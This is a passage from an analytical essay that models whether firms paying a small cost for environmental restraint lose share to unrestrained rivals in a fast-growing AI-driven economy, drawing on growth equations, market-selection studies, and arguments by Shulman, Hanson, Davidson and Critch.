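Zhu and Zhu hope that AI will offset its own heat by eliminating waste elsewhere, for example by planning better routes for cargo ships. This might help today, but it cannot make room for many doublings. Eliminating all of the world's present energy use would make room for 20 terawatts, less than 2% of the amount at which heat becomes a serious problem. Their other suggestion, moving computers into space, could raise the limit enormously, but it would be difficult because computers in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiation. Cooling gigawatts of computers in orbit would take several square kilometres of radiators.

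### What each count does to the restrained share

These are the restrained firms' shares from an equal start, if the growth penalty never changes:

| Doublings of the unrestrained firms | Penalty of 1% | Penalty of 10% | Penalty of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 49% | 40% | 16% |
| 13 | 48% | 29% | 3% |
| 44 | 42% | 5% | 0.0005% |

A 1% restraint cost causes a penalty of about 1% in a machine economy that reinvests everything. That penalty barely matters even if firms go on to use all the Sun's energy. A penalty of 40%, a little less than Binder's figure for solar power and batteries compared with cheap fossil fuels, is severe within six doublings. The bottom right figure is unrealistic because no cost of replacing coal and oil could last for 44 doublings.

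The number of doublings matters most in the middle column. The restrained firms fall to a tenth of the economy if the penalty is 53% over six doublings, 24% over thirteen, or 7% over 44. Whether a 10% penalty is tolerable therefore depends heavily on whether growth stops on Earth.

Counting doublings of the whole economy slightly understates the loss. If the unrestrained firms start with half of the world's energy and end with nearly all of it, they go through almost one more doubling than the economy does. With a penalty of 40%, a seventh doubling would lower the restrained firms' share from 16% to 13%.

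### Shulman and Hanson on the race into space

Shulman made a similar argument about limits in 2012, using a race between two civilisations. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with people living happy lives, while the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. Both send out robotic probes that build more probes wherever they land. The Eudaimonians' probes must also carry instructions for what to do after the race, but these would take up perhaps a billionth of each probe's memory and slow it by a trillionth. Over ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year.

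In an endless universe, even that handicap would let the faster probes eventually surround the slower ones and take nearly everything else. But the universe is expanding, which puts all but the nearest few billion light-years out of reach, so the competition ends before the handicap has time to matter. As Shulman wrote, "There isn't room to reach the infinite limit."

For firms, the argument holds only if the penalty, p, is small compared with 1/N, where N is the number of doublings left. If p equals 1/N, the odds fall by exactly half, so a penalty of about 17% halves them over six doublings and one of about 2.3% halves them over 44. Shulman's penalty of a trillionth is far below any such threshold, but only because the Eudaimonians postpone nearly everything they care about until the race is over. Restrained firms cannot wait until then to keep the air breathable.

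*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) describes a much harsher race. Colonists send "seeds" from star to star, and most seeds die on the way. If a colony at the front could expect more than one of its seeds to survive and found a new colony, it could accept fewer survivors in exchange for more speed and pull ahead. So the colonies that stay in front travel so fast that only one seed survives on average. In Hanson's later essay, they spend almost nothing on luxuries and do not care what happens to a star system after their seeds have left it.

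This picture assumes that nobody can enforce ownership of empty star systems, that colonists vary in their aims and pass them on, and that the race lasts for many generations without a strong government to control it. Hanson gave these conditions together at least a 5% chance of applying to at least 5% of our descendants. A government that kept every colony to the same rules could slow expansion as much as it liked, but only if it acted before the fastest colonists got too far away to catch.

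Hanson largely agreed with Shulman in the comments. He said patient colonists could end up with a large part of the unburned resources if they controlled a large part of the frontier at the start and first competed as aggressively as everyone else. They would have to wait to use a star system until it was too far behind the front to affect the race. Hanson thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Someone pointed out in another comment that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find it in a person.

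Hanson's own essay makes the second condition look less demanding. Colonists can stay competitive for a long time while leaving a few settlers behind at old stars, because this takes very few resources and competition selects against it only weakly. The first settlers could also defend a star system against later arrivals without using many resources.

The first condition is the harder one for restrained firms. Hanson's model implies that colonists who want to win the race should not leave the solar system until growth there slows. Much of the doubling around the Sun would then happen before the race between stars begins. If firms used the Sun's whole output first, restrained firms with a constant 1% penalty would start that race with 42% of the economy, but those with a 10% penalty would start with 5%. Earth would be the first place the fastest colonists left behind, and they would have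 no reason to care about its condition.

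## Steady, accelerating and saturated growth

With a 1% growth penalty and an equal start, the restrained firms still hold 48% of the economy when their rivals have grown a thousandfold. That figure assumes that the two groups' growth rates stay in proportion, even if they rise and fall. If a shortage of chips halves both rates for ten years, the restrained firms lose share half as fast, but they lose as much each time their rivals double as they would have without the shortage.

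Karev and Berezovskaya (2018), in *Struggle for Existence*, prove a general version of this for biological populations. If every type's growth rate is its own constant multiplied by a factor common to all types, such as how much food is left, the shares pass through the same values as under steady growth. The common factor affects only how quickly they do so. They call this the population's "internal time", which can run faster or slower than clock time. For firms, internal time can be measured in doublings of the unrestrained group.

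The rule fails if a group's growth rate depends on its own size, because the larger group then speeds up more than the smaller one. It can also fail after growth stops, since firms still replace worn-out machines and may compete for the places those machines leave.

### A lead that widens by itself

Tom Davidson's 2025 essay for Forethought asks whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. It starts from the feedback loop of a machine economy, in which output buys more labour, which produces more output. Davidson expects this loop, together with older ones, to make growth rates rise as economies grow. If each country's growth rate depends on its own size, the largest country grows fastest, and its lead widens until it produces over 99% of world output.

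The essay gives an example of how faster growth could widen the gap in output between two countries on the same growth path. At today's growth of 3% a year, a country whose economy is 50% larger than another's is about 14 years ahead. It stays 14 years ahead as growth speeds up. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large.

Davidson illustrates the argument with hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate is proportional to size:

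Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the starting size and k sets the speed. Output becomes infinite when kY₀t reaches 1, so the equation must stop describing any real economy before then.

To add restraint, let both groups start at size 1, and let the restrained firms grow at 1 − p times the rate of unrestrained firms of the same size. After time t, the unrestrained firms' size G and the restrained firms' size R are

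G = 1 / (1 − kt)

R = 1 / (1 − (1 − p)kt)

The first equation gives kt = 1 − 1/G. Putting this into the second gives

R = G / (1 + p(G − 1))

With a penalty of 1%, the restrained firms are only 1,000/10.99 = 91 times their starting size when their rivals are 1,000 times theirs. They then hold 91/1,091 of the economy, or 8%, and are growing at about 9% of their rivals' rate, so the penalty has risen from 1% to 91%.

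R stays below 1/p however large G becomes. The restrained firms therefore grow less than 100-fold before their rivals' size goes to infinity if the penalty is 1%, and less than tenfold if it is 10%.

The penalty does so much damage because most of the growth happens at the end. If the runaway date is ten years off, the unrestrained firms take five years to double once and another two and a half to double again, but their tenth doubling takes less than four days. The restrained firms follow the same path 1% more slowly, so when the unrestrained firms finish their tenth doubling, the restrained firms are about 36 days behind, which by then is a gap of three and a half doublings. In the first five years, a 36-day delay would have made almost no difference to their relative size.

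### How strongly growth might accelerate

Hyperbolas have a poor record as forecasts. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data and predicted that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe this forecast in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* and note, a month before the predicted date, that the population is still finite.

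The general idea of accelerating growth has better support. Roodman (2026) fitted a model with random shocks to the history of world output, and the fitted model implies an explosion, with a median date of 2047. Roodman also suggests that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth, although growth over the last two centuries looks more stable than growth in the model. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth accelerates if two feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In the first loop, discoveries in one field help research in others, and in the second, higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors leads to runaway growth within six years. Trammell and Korinek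 are more cautious, and conclude that automating research may not transform growth unless machines also take over production.

For the restrained firms' share, the important number is how many times a group doubles before its growth rate doubles. In the hyperbolic equation it doubles once. Another Forethought study, on the industrial explosion, estimates one to five times for robots. Li and colleagues use values for AI software that imply about 2.6, though only as an illustration. If the growth rate is proportional to size to the power ε, this number is 1/ε, and the same derivation as before gives

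R/G = (1 + p(G^ε − 1))^(−1/ε)

These are the restrained firms' shares from an equal start with a penalty of 1%:

| Growth of the unrestrained firms | Steady growth | Growth rate doubles every 5 doublings | Every 2.6 doublings | Every doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 49.4% | 49.3% | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| 100-fold | 48.8% | 48.1% | 46.9% | 33.4% |
| 1,000-fold | 48.3% | 46.3% | 41.8% | 8.3% |
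| Million-fold | 46.6% | 33.4% | 4.9% | 0.01% |

The 8% therefore comes from the most extreme value in Forethought's range. At the other end of the range, acceleration reduces the restrained firms' share by only two more percentage points during thousandfold growth, and the limit on their size rises from 100 to ten billion times their starting size. Over millionfold growth, however, even the mildest acceleration in the table noticeably reduces their share. Few industries could grow that much on Earth, but a small AI industry that expanded into space could.

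Li and colleagues also found that diverting a constant share of an AI developer's automated researchers to other work, such as safety, only postpones the runaway date. With their illustrative numbers, diverting 1% of the researchers would postpone a date 17 months away by about a week. A developer without rivals would hardly notice the delay, but a rival that diverted nobody would do most of its growing in that week. The same paper shows that runaway growth at a fixed date depends on new ideas speeding up research immediately. If every idea takes three months to deploy, growth still accelerates but never becomes infinite. A slower developer would then keep falling behind, but without a runaway date, there would be no fixed limit on its size.

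Accelerating growth can also favour the restrained firms, because a small early lead can outweigh a 1% penalty. *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network* (Kamimura and Kaneko, 2017) explains that hyperbolic growth among molecules leads to "survival of the first". The type with the larger product of starting size and growth constant wins. *The monetary growth order* (2012) predicts the same in economies with increasing returns, where the most common type survives. With a 1% penalty, the restrained firms win if they start with slightly more than 50.25% of the capital. If they start with 52%, they hold nearly 99% by the time they have grown a thousandfold.

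### When technology and trade spread growth

The widening lead depends on each group growing by its own efforts. Firms in one economy buy machines from each other and learn from each other's products, so a breakthrough at one of them may speed up all of them. Suppose every firm's growth rate depends on the size of the whole economy, S. The unrestrained firms then grow at kS and the restrained firms at (1 − p)kS. S may grow as explosively as it likes, but at every moment the restrained firms' growth rate is 1 − p times their rivals', so

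R = G^(1−p)

This is exactly the steady-growth formula. After thousandfold growth the restrained firms hold 48% again, not 8%.

In practice, a firm's growth rate might depend partly on its own size and partly on the size of the whole economy. The second part multiplies both groups' rates equally, so it cancels out. If the economy's growth rate doubles each time the economy doubles in size, but only a fifth of that acceleration comes from a group's own size, the "every 5 doublings" column applies and the restrained firms still hold 46%.

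Davidson discusses this problem at length because it is also the main obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest of the world. Part of the problem is trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the countries that produce the rest could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks this is achievable. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies already have more than half.

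A leading country would also lose output if it stopped trading with the rest of the world, because no country makes everything it needs. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level, mainly because different countries perform different steps of chipmaking. Davidson does not find this a strong objection, since a leader could withdraw gradually and might accept a few weeks of slower growth in exchange for dominance. Unrestrained firms would face the same choice if their suppliers included restrained firms.

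Davidson is more persuaded by the spread of technology. Copying is easier than inventing, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how its performance rose with computing time. Anyone who buys a robot or a chip can also take it apart to learn how it works.

AI companies would also have strong reasons to sell to everyone. Their systems would be most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and manual workers, most of which are outside the United States. In Forethought's example, workers in Germany follow instructions from American AI systems to build better robots with the machines already there. If several AI companies compete for the work, the German factory owners may keep most of the profit. The robots also build the next generation in Germany, so the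 new industry starts out spread across the world and stays that way.

A government could try to stop this by banning such sales. Companies would be unlikely to stop on their own, because the buyer and seller both profit from a sale, while the seller's whole country ends up with a smaller future share. Davidson considers two groups that might impose a ban. The United States and its allies could extend their current export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries, or a small group could seize power in the leading country and block trade for its own benefit. Members of a winning bloc would have some reason to hesitate, because if 51 equal owners can leave 49 behind, 26 of them can later do the same to the other 25. But Davidson thinks a shared ideology could keep a bloc together, and a government could stop its own economy from splitting.

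Blocs like these could differ in how well they protect the environment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that authoritarian countries may expand their industry faster because they save more or are more willing to ignore environmental regulations, and that this could shift power decisively away from democracies. Export controls would keep the stricter countries' technology from their rivals, but they would also make each bloc's growth depend more on its own size. That would help the stricter countries only if they were already ahead.

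Technology might also spread too slowly to matter. If copying a product takes six months, the copier is a sixtieth of a doubling behind when the economy doubles every 30 years, but six doublings behind when it doubles every month. AI could speed up copying as much as it speeds up invention, but only if the followers' AI is nearly as good as the leader's. That condition seems likely to hold for firms that share customers and suppliers, unless there is a monopoly or a blockade. The steady-growth formula is therefore a better starting point for such firms than the hyperbolic one.

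### Could one company outgrow the world?

An appendix to Davidson's essay describes how a monopoly might arise. The first company to automate AI research could get far enough ahead to buy most of the world's AI chips, or it could lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its competitors. It would then control nearly all the world's cognitive labour, because AI would be doing far more of that work than people.

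To outgrow the rest of the world, an AI company would still need factories and machines. Forethought puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. If a company acquired $1 trillion of it and had nine months before a competitor caught up, its capital would need to double every month. It would then have $512 trillion, more than everyone else combined. Davidson expected capital to double about once a year immediately after human-level AI arrived, so he thought this unlikely. According to a later note, it is better to start from the more capable AI that would exist after a rapid burst of software improvement, which makes monthly doublings more plausible. The appendix concludes that a company could conceivably outgrow the world but probably would not, partly because its government would have strong security reasons to intervene.

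A small growth penalty from environmental restraint would hardly affect the outcome of this race. With a penalty of 1%, the company would have $481 trillion after nine months instead of $512 trillion, and with any penalty below about 4% it would still have more than $400 trillion. A penalty of 43%, Binder's figure for solar power and batteries, would lengthen the race to 15 months, and the company might have lost its monopoly by then. Such a company is also the clearest case of growth that depends on a firm's own size. Davidson notes that a company can coordinate its sales more easily than a country can, so it would give away less of its technology.

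### When no room is left

Whether a lead lasts after growth stops depends on what stopped the growth. In the ten-year example, suppose the unrestrained firms stop at 1,000 times their original size because their technology cannot improve further. If land and energy are still available, the restrained firms reach the same size 37 days later, and each group again has half the economy. Forethought likewise expects countries to catch up with a leader that has reached the limits of technology, unless the leader has already claimed the available resources. If the unrestrained firms instead stopped because they had taken all the available resources, the restrained firms would stay at 8% of the economy.

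The restrained firms' share after that depends on how firms replace their machines. In the simplest model, the logistic equation, growth slows by the same factor for every type as room runs out, and stops when none is left. Karev and Berezovskaya show that the shares then stop changing, which they call "survival of everybody". A 1% penalty and thousandfold growth would leave the restrained firms with 48% permanently.

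Argasinski and Broom (2013), in *The nest site lottery*, object that the logistic equation makes deaths stop along with births, so that the animals in a full population are immortal. Their model has a limited number of nest sites. Each death frees one site, and a newborn picked at random takes it. A type that produces more young gets more sites, even though the total population no longer changes.

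For firms, the nest sites are plots of land with a supply of energy. Suppose restrained firms and their rivals share 1,000 plots equally, and a tenth of all machines wear out each year, freeing 100 plots. With a restraint cost of 1%, the restrained firms build 99 machines for every 100 their rivals build. If freed plots go to new machines at random, the restrained firms win 49.75 of the 100. They gave up 50, so they lose a quarter of a plot a year, and their odds fall by 0.1%. In general, the odds fall each year by about the restraint cost, c, times the rate of wear.

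At a cost of 1% and wear of 10% a year, the odds halve in about 690 years. With wear of 30%, the estimate for AI chips, they halve in 230 years. If machines last about a year, like the thin solar panels in Binder's design, wear is about 100% and the odds halve in 69 years.

The loss could be slower than this for two reasons. If a full economy's yearly output equals the value of its capital, and 10% of that capital wears out each year, replacements take only a tenth of output. A restrained firm could pay for habitability out of the rest and still build as many machines as its rivals, unless competition for plots forced everyone to put all their output into building. Clean energy would also be relatively cheaper, because capital invested in a solar farm would no longer be giving up the chance to multiply elsewhere.

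Durability also matters more once the economy is full. Argasinski and Broom find that competition for sites favours the type with the most offspring per death. A restrained firm in a full economy could therefore make up for a 1% cost with machines that last 1% longer, whereas in a growing economy with the same output and wear, they would have to last 11% longer.

A firm would do much worse if it showed restraint by stopping its growth early. In another of Karev and Berezovskaya's models, types grow equally fast when there is plenty of room but differ in how large the total population can get before they start to shrink. The type that tolerates the most crowding eventually displaces all the others. Suppose restrained firms shrink whenever the heat from the world's machines exceeds some limit, and their rivals' limit is about 11% higher. The rivals keep the total above the restrained firms'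 limit, so the restrained firms keep shrinking. If both groups could double every year when there was plenty of room, the ratio of the restrained firms' machines to their rivals' would halve roughly every nine years. The restraint would not keep the Earth cool either, because the rivals would expand to replace the machines that the restrained firms gave up.

Secure property rights in land and energy would prevent all these losses. If a firm keeps the plot when its machine wears out, it can build a replacement there however much its rivals produce, as long as it can afford to, so its share need not fall. Even without full property rights, the loss might stop by itself if each group found it harder to expand as it grew. Kamimura and Kaneko show that in this case a rare group can always increase its share, so both groups survive.

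Without such protection, a limit on the number of doublings no longer preserves the restrained firms' share, because machines keep wearing out after growth stops. After thirteen doublings with a 1% penalty, the restrained firms have 48% of the economy. If freed plots then go to whoever builds the most, and 10% of machines wear out each year, a 1% restraint cost reduces that share to 25% after a thousand years and to 0.6% after five thousand. Likewise, the race between Shulman's two civilisations ends before a tiny handicap can matter, but the slower one keeps its part of the universe only if the faster one cannot move in whenever something there needs replacing.

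## Competition for customers and investors, and copying between firms

In the growth model, a firm expands by turning its own output into machines, so a 1% cost from environmental restraint lowers its share only as fast as its rivals' capital outgrows its own. But shares can change before anyone builds a new factory, because customers can switch suppliers in a day, investors can move their money, and a firm can drop its environmental policy at its next board meeting.

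### How customers respond to a higher price

Suppose a restrained firm makes a machine part for $101 and an unrestrained firm makes the same part for $100. If buyers see no difference between the parts, the unrestrained firm can charge $100.90 and win every order. The restrained firm then loses its whole market at once because its costs are 1% higher. This is Bertrand competition, in which firms selling identical products undercut each other until prices are close to costs.

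The unrestrained firm can do this only if it can fill all the orders. If it owns half the industry's factories and already runs them day and night, half the buyers have to go to the restrained firm. The price then rises until buyers want no more than the two firms can make. The restrained firm sells everything it produces and earns a dollar less on each part, so its share falls only as its rival builds more factories, as in the growth model. A fast-growing machine economy would probably be short of factories most of the time, which would protect makers of physical goods from suddenly losing their customers.

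Most products also differ in quality, location or reputation, so a slightly higher price drives away only some customers. The elasticity of demand measures how many. With an elasticity of 5, charging 1% more than a rival multiplies the ratio of a firm's sales to the rival's by 1.01⁻⁵, or 0.951, a drop of about 5%. If the two firms would sell equal amounts at equal prices, the more expensive one now has 48.8% of the market and the other has 51.2%.

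| Elasticity of demand | Restrained share if it charges 1% more | Restrained share if it charges 10% more |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.5% | 45.2% |
| 5 | 48.8% | 38.3% |
| 50 | 37.8% | 0.8% |
| 500 | 0.7% | practically zero |

The last row is close to Bertrand competition. The right-hand column is relevant to clean power because solar panels and batteries would add roughly 7% to 17% to the cost of a data centre.

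The restrained firm loses these customers only once. While the price difference stays at 1% and the elasticity at 5, its share stays at 48.8%. A 1% growth penalty reduces its share by the same amount in about seven doublings, and then keeps reducing it.

The firm could also absorb the cost instead of raising its price. At an elasticity of 5, the most profitable price is 25% above cost, so the unrestrained firm charges $125 per part. If the restrained firm charges the same, it keeps its customers but earns $24 per part instead of $25. If it can fund expansion only from profits, it will grow about 4% more slowly than its rival each year. A restrained firm that can pass the cost on to its customers may therefore keep more of its share in the long run than one that absorbs it.

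### Customers who leave gradually

Customers may also keep leaving for as long as the price difference lasts, because they learn about cheaper suppliers slowly and their contracts end at different times. Evolutionary economists describe this with a version of the replicator equation in which costs take the place of growth rates. If firms differ only in their restraint costs, its simplest form is

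dxᵢ/dt = δ xᵢ (c̄ − cᵢ)

where xᵢ is firm i's share of the market, cᵢ its restraint cost and c̄ the average restraint cost, with each firm weighted by its share. The selection coefficient, δ, measures how quickly customers respond. The restrained firms' odds shrink at the rate δc, so they halve every 0.693/(δc) years. With a restraint cost of 1%, that is 693 years if δ is 0.1 a year, 69 years if it is 1, and seven years if it is 10. If δ is extremely large, the restrained firms lose nearly everything at once, as in Bertrand competition.

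The growth model has the same form. When the whole cost comes out of reinvestment, the growth gap is cA, where A is output per unit of capital and takes the place of δ.

Metcalfe's *Competition, Fisher's Principle and Increasing Returns in the Selection Process* (1994) applies replicator dynamics to competing firms. Fisher's principle relates how fast an average changes to how much the population varies. In the equation above, the average restraint cost falls each year by δ times the variance of restraint costs. If half the market has a cost of 1%, the other half has none and δ is 1, the average falls from 0.5% by only 0.0025 percentage points in the first year. If 99% of the market has the 1% cost, the average falls about 25 times more slowly, because restraint costs vary less across the market.

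Metcalfe also considers increasing returns, which can help or hurt restrained firms. If a firm's unit cost falls by 10% each time it doubles in size, a restrained firm 7% larger than its rival would make up for a 1% restraint cost and gain customers. A restrained firm smaller than its rival would fall behind faster than it would from the restraint cost alone.

### The market for AI models

The market for AI models came close to Bertrand competition in late 2024. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, compared the leading models using a public ranking in which people judge which of two models gives the better answer. Based on the scores, OpenAI's best model would beat Google's about 55% of the time, and the best model from Anthropic, then in fourth place, about 58% of the time. OpenAI had been far ahead in September 2023, but 16 developers had passed its original GPT-4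 model by November 2024. Meta gave its models away, and many observers thought the leading companies' prices barely covered the cost of running their models.

In less than 20 months, OpenAI had also cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92%. At that pace, costs fall by 1% every two or three days. A developer with a 1% restraint cost would always be two or three days behind an otherwise identical rival. Few customers would notice that delay unless they were choosing between models equally good at their task.

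Some customers also stay with one AI system because they are used to it and find it expensive or tiresome to learn another, according to *Neural Network Effects*, the Institute for New Economic Thinking's summary of the same research. This probably helped OpenAI, which still led in users and revenue in late 2024 although its rivals' models were nearly as good. Such inertia would protect a restrained firm that already had many customers and hold back one that was just starting. *Neural Network Effects* also warns of feedback loops that could let one company take most of the market. More users generate more data, which improves the model and attracts more users, and a company with better AI can use it to build the next generation sooner. These loops could turn a small loss of customers into a large one.

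Firms' relative sizes can also change quickly, as when Anthropic's revenue overtook OpenAI's in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue was still growing, so the change probably came more from new spending than from customers leaving OpenAI.

AI models therefore fit the differentiated case better than the Bertrand one. Customers do switch over a year or two, as in the replicator version, but they seem to respond to quality and new abilities, and there is little evidence that a 1% cost difference would move them. Bertrand competition better describes the market for models that anyone can download, because several companies can sell access to exactly the same system and a buyer has little reason to pay one of them 1% more.

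### How strongly real markets select

In *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues tested whether more productive firms take business from less productive ones. They followed Italian manufacturers from 1991 to 2004 and French ones from 1989 to 2004, all with at least 20 employees. They measured productivity as value added per worker and growth as the change in inflation-adjusted sales. More productive firms had clearly higher profit margins but hardly grew faster. Productivity usually explained less than 5% of the variation in growth, and profit margins explained about 5%.

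Bottazzi and colleagues averaged each firm's results over periods of four or five years and found no sign that the effect builds up over time. In about half of the industries, they could not distinguish the link between productivity and growth from zero. Productive firms tended to stay productive from year to year, but a firm's growth in one year was a poor guide to its growth in the next, so a lasting advantage in productivity evidently did not produce a lasting advantage in growth.

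*Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) extended the test to 36,144 manufacturers in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, mostly between 2000 and 2007. Its method included the effect of a firm's average productivity, which the earlier method had left out. Productivity explained between 14% and 19% of the variation in growth in the typical industry, more than in the earlier test. Nearly all of this came from changes in a firm's productivity rather than from how productive it already was.

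Their estimates give a rough forecast for a restrained firm. In the typical industry, firms whose relative productivity rose by 1% had about 0.2 percentage points more sales growth in the same year. The previous year's productivity had an effect of about the same size in the opposite direction. If a restraint cost permanently lowered a firm's productivity by 1%, the firm would therefore lose about 0.2% of its sales, but only once. From an equal start, its share would fall from 50% to 49.95%. This looks like the case of differentiated products, with customers who respond very weakly.

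The same data show that firms can stay in business despite being far less productive than their competitors. In Britain, a firm one standard deviation above its industry's average productivity was more than three times as productive as a firm one standard deviation below it. Selection was no stronger in Britain and the United States, despite their freer markets, than in France and Germany. It was somewhat stronger among small and medium-sized firms.

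Bottazzi and colleagues suggest that many firms in the same industry do not really compete. Fiat and Ferrari both make cars but sell to different people. Firms also differ in how much they want to invest or expand abroad, so a very efficient firm may choose to stay small. A restrained firm might survive for the same reasons.

These findings are less reassuring over long periods. Suppose δ is 0.05, so that a firm with a 1% advantage gains 0.05% on its rivals each year. Given how widely firms' productivity and growth vary, lasting differences in productivity would explain less than 1% of the variation in growth, and researchers could easily miss their effect in eight years of data. Yet a firm one standard deviation above the average would double its odds against an average firm in about 28 years. A 1% restraint cost, by contrast, would take about 1,400 years to halve a firm's odds.

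The way productivity is measured may also hide some of the selection. Value added depends on prices as well as on how much a firm makes, so an efficient firm that passes its savings on to customers may sell more without looking more productive in its accounts. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, avoided this problem by studying industries where they could observe each producer's prices and quantities separately. Prices tended to be lower at producers that were physically more efficient and higher at those that earned more revenue from the same inputs. Earlier research had not separated efficiency from demand, so it understated how much each helps a producer survive.

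Markets select on profit, and efficiency is only one source of profit. A firm that accepts 1% higher costs to limit environmental damage loses nothing if its customers will pay 1% more. Human customers might, because they breathe the air, but the automated companies in Critch's Production Web, which sell mostly to each other, probably would not.

Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, found that growth among newly founded American firms also depended on changes in relative productivity. Selection was stronger in services, in low-technology industries and in industries not dominated by a few large firms. More productive new firms were more likely to survive, but more profitable ones were not, and neither productivity nor profitability explained much of the difference in failure rates.

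All this evidence comes from economies in which people choose suppliers, often out of habit and without comparing every price. AI buyers could compare thousands of offers a second and renegotiate contracts daily, which would raise δ. In Critch's story, highly automated companies pull ahead partly because they can negotiate more deals at once. The value of δ from these studies is therefore reasonable for the first years of a machine economy, but may be far too low for later years.

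### Investors who chase higher returns

A small difference in returns can cause a large difference in growth if firms depend on outside money. Suppose two firms in the earlier machine economy with 10% wear each start with 100 units of capital and produce 100 units of output in the first year. If both reinvest everything they can, the firm with a 1% restraint cost grows at 0.89 a year and its unrestrained rival at 0.90.

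Suppose each firm pays its owners half of what it could have reinvested, and the owners put all of that money into whichever firm earns more. The restrained firm keeps 49.5 units and loses 10 to wear, so it grows at 0.395 a year. The unrestrained firm keeps 50, loses 10 and receives 99.5 from both firms' owners, so it grows at 1.395. This raises the restrained firm's growth penalty from 1.1% to 72%. If the payouts continue, its share falls from 50% to 30% in one year and to 4% in five. If each firm reinvested the full amount itself, the restrained firm would still have 48.8% after five years.

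The effect is large even if most investors ignore differences in return. If the owners put only a tenth of their money where the return is higher and split the rest evenly, the penalty is still 11%.

Investors could not easily tell from results which firm was better, because at a volatility of 20 percentage points, luck would hide a one-point gap for about 400 years. But an investor who reads the restrained firm's accounts can see its environmental spending immediately. Keeping that spending secret would help restrained firms, although it would also make them harder for sympathetic investors to find.

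In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) tested the claim, which they trace to Milton Friedman and others, that markets weed out firms that do not maximize profit. In their first model, firms have no outside capital, and each owner can invest only in their own firm. Survival then depends on the return on investment multiplied by the owner's discount factor, which is the value the owner places today on a dollar next year. If this number stays lower for one owner than for another, the first owner's share of all capital falls towards zero.

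Patience can therefore make up for the lower returns that come with restraint. Suppose a restrained owner gets back 1% less on each investment than an unrestrained owner, but values next year's dollar at 97 cents while the unrestrained owner values it at 95 cents. Multiplying each owner's patience by its relative return gives 0.97 × 0.99, or about 0.960, for the restrained owner and 0.95 for the unrestrained owner, so the unrestrained owner eventually disappears. If both owners are equally patient, the one with the higher return outlasts the other.

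Blume and Easley then let owners invest in any firm. If all investors forecast correctly, they never put money into a less profitable firm, so it cannot start. This is Bertrand competition for capital, and restrained firms would not survive it if their investors cared only about returns.

The outcome can be very different when investors sometimes forecast badly. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, an investor always puts part of their wealth into a technology that produces 20% less than an available alternative. The other investor would forecast prices correctly if everyone else did too, but does not allow for the first investor's mistakes. The mistaken investor puts the rest of their wealth into a product that is in short supply, and its high price more than makes up for the bad investment. Unless the other investor starts with more than 99.9% of all wealth, the mistaken one survives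 with a share that keeps moving between roughly 29% and 62%, and the inferior technology stays in use indefinitely.

The example is contrived, since Blume and Easley chose the investment rules to produce this result. An investor who forecast correctly whatever the others did would have won, but Blume and Easley consider such an investor unrealistic because nobody could predict other people's mistakes so precisely. The example still shows that unprofitable firms can survive if outside money keeps coming in, and that once capital can move, selection acts on investors instead of firms.

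This suggests a way for restrained firms to avoid the 72% penalty. If people who care about habitability own half of all capital and keep it in restrained firms, those firms continue to receive money. These investors' wealth grows more slowly than other investors' wealth, but only by the original one percentage point a year, which halves the ratio between the two in about 69 years. The restrained firms' share then depends on how loyal their investors are and how much they save.

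*Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) models how quickly investors lose their wealth when they misjudge the economy's average growth rate. Investors survive in the long run only if they have the lowest "survival index", which depends on the accuracy of their beliefs, their patience and their risk aversion. If investors differ only in their beliefs, the mistaken ones eventually lose out, but with realistic values, Yan found this process "excessively slow". If they also differ even slightly in patience or risk aversion, an investor who is badly and persistently wrong can come to dominate the market.

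Yan's result on mistaken beliefs does not apply directly to people who fund restrained firms, since they may know exactly what they are giving up, but the result on preferences does. In the earlier model of owners' spending, the capital of an owner with an impatience of 1% a year and an output of 0.99 per unit of capital grows as fast as that of an owner with an impatience of 2% and an output of 1. Few people would notice such a difference in patience, but it offsets a 1% restraint cost.

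### Critch's argument about copying

Firms can also change their own behaviour, and in manufacturing this seems to matter more than customers moving between firms. Dosi and colleagues divided each industry's productivity growth into the part that came from firms becoming more productive and the part that came from more productive firms gaining a larger share of the workers. The second part accounted for only 10% of the growth in the typical French industry, 9% in the United States, 6% in Britain and −1% in Germany. If restraint disappears in the same way as old production methods, most of the loss will come from firms that give it up.

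Critch expects something like this. In a discussion with Christiano, Critch imagined two rival cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A group within A starts to favour efficient business practices over those values and makes A more productive. B's leaders want to keep their influence, and the easiest way is to invest in that group or copy it. This increases the number of organisations that care only about power or production, and these organisations have an incentive to persuade everyone else that they are harmless. By the time A's leaders want to rein in the group, they have little power over it.

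Christiano asked why the group in A was ahead in the first place. He agreed that the group would have an advantage once copying it had become the best way to gain influence, but that assumes what Critch needs to explain. Caring about human welfare would not hold B back much, since it would take few of B's resources and B could invest the rest.

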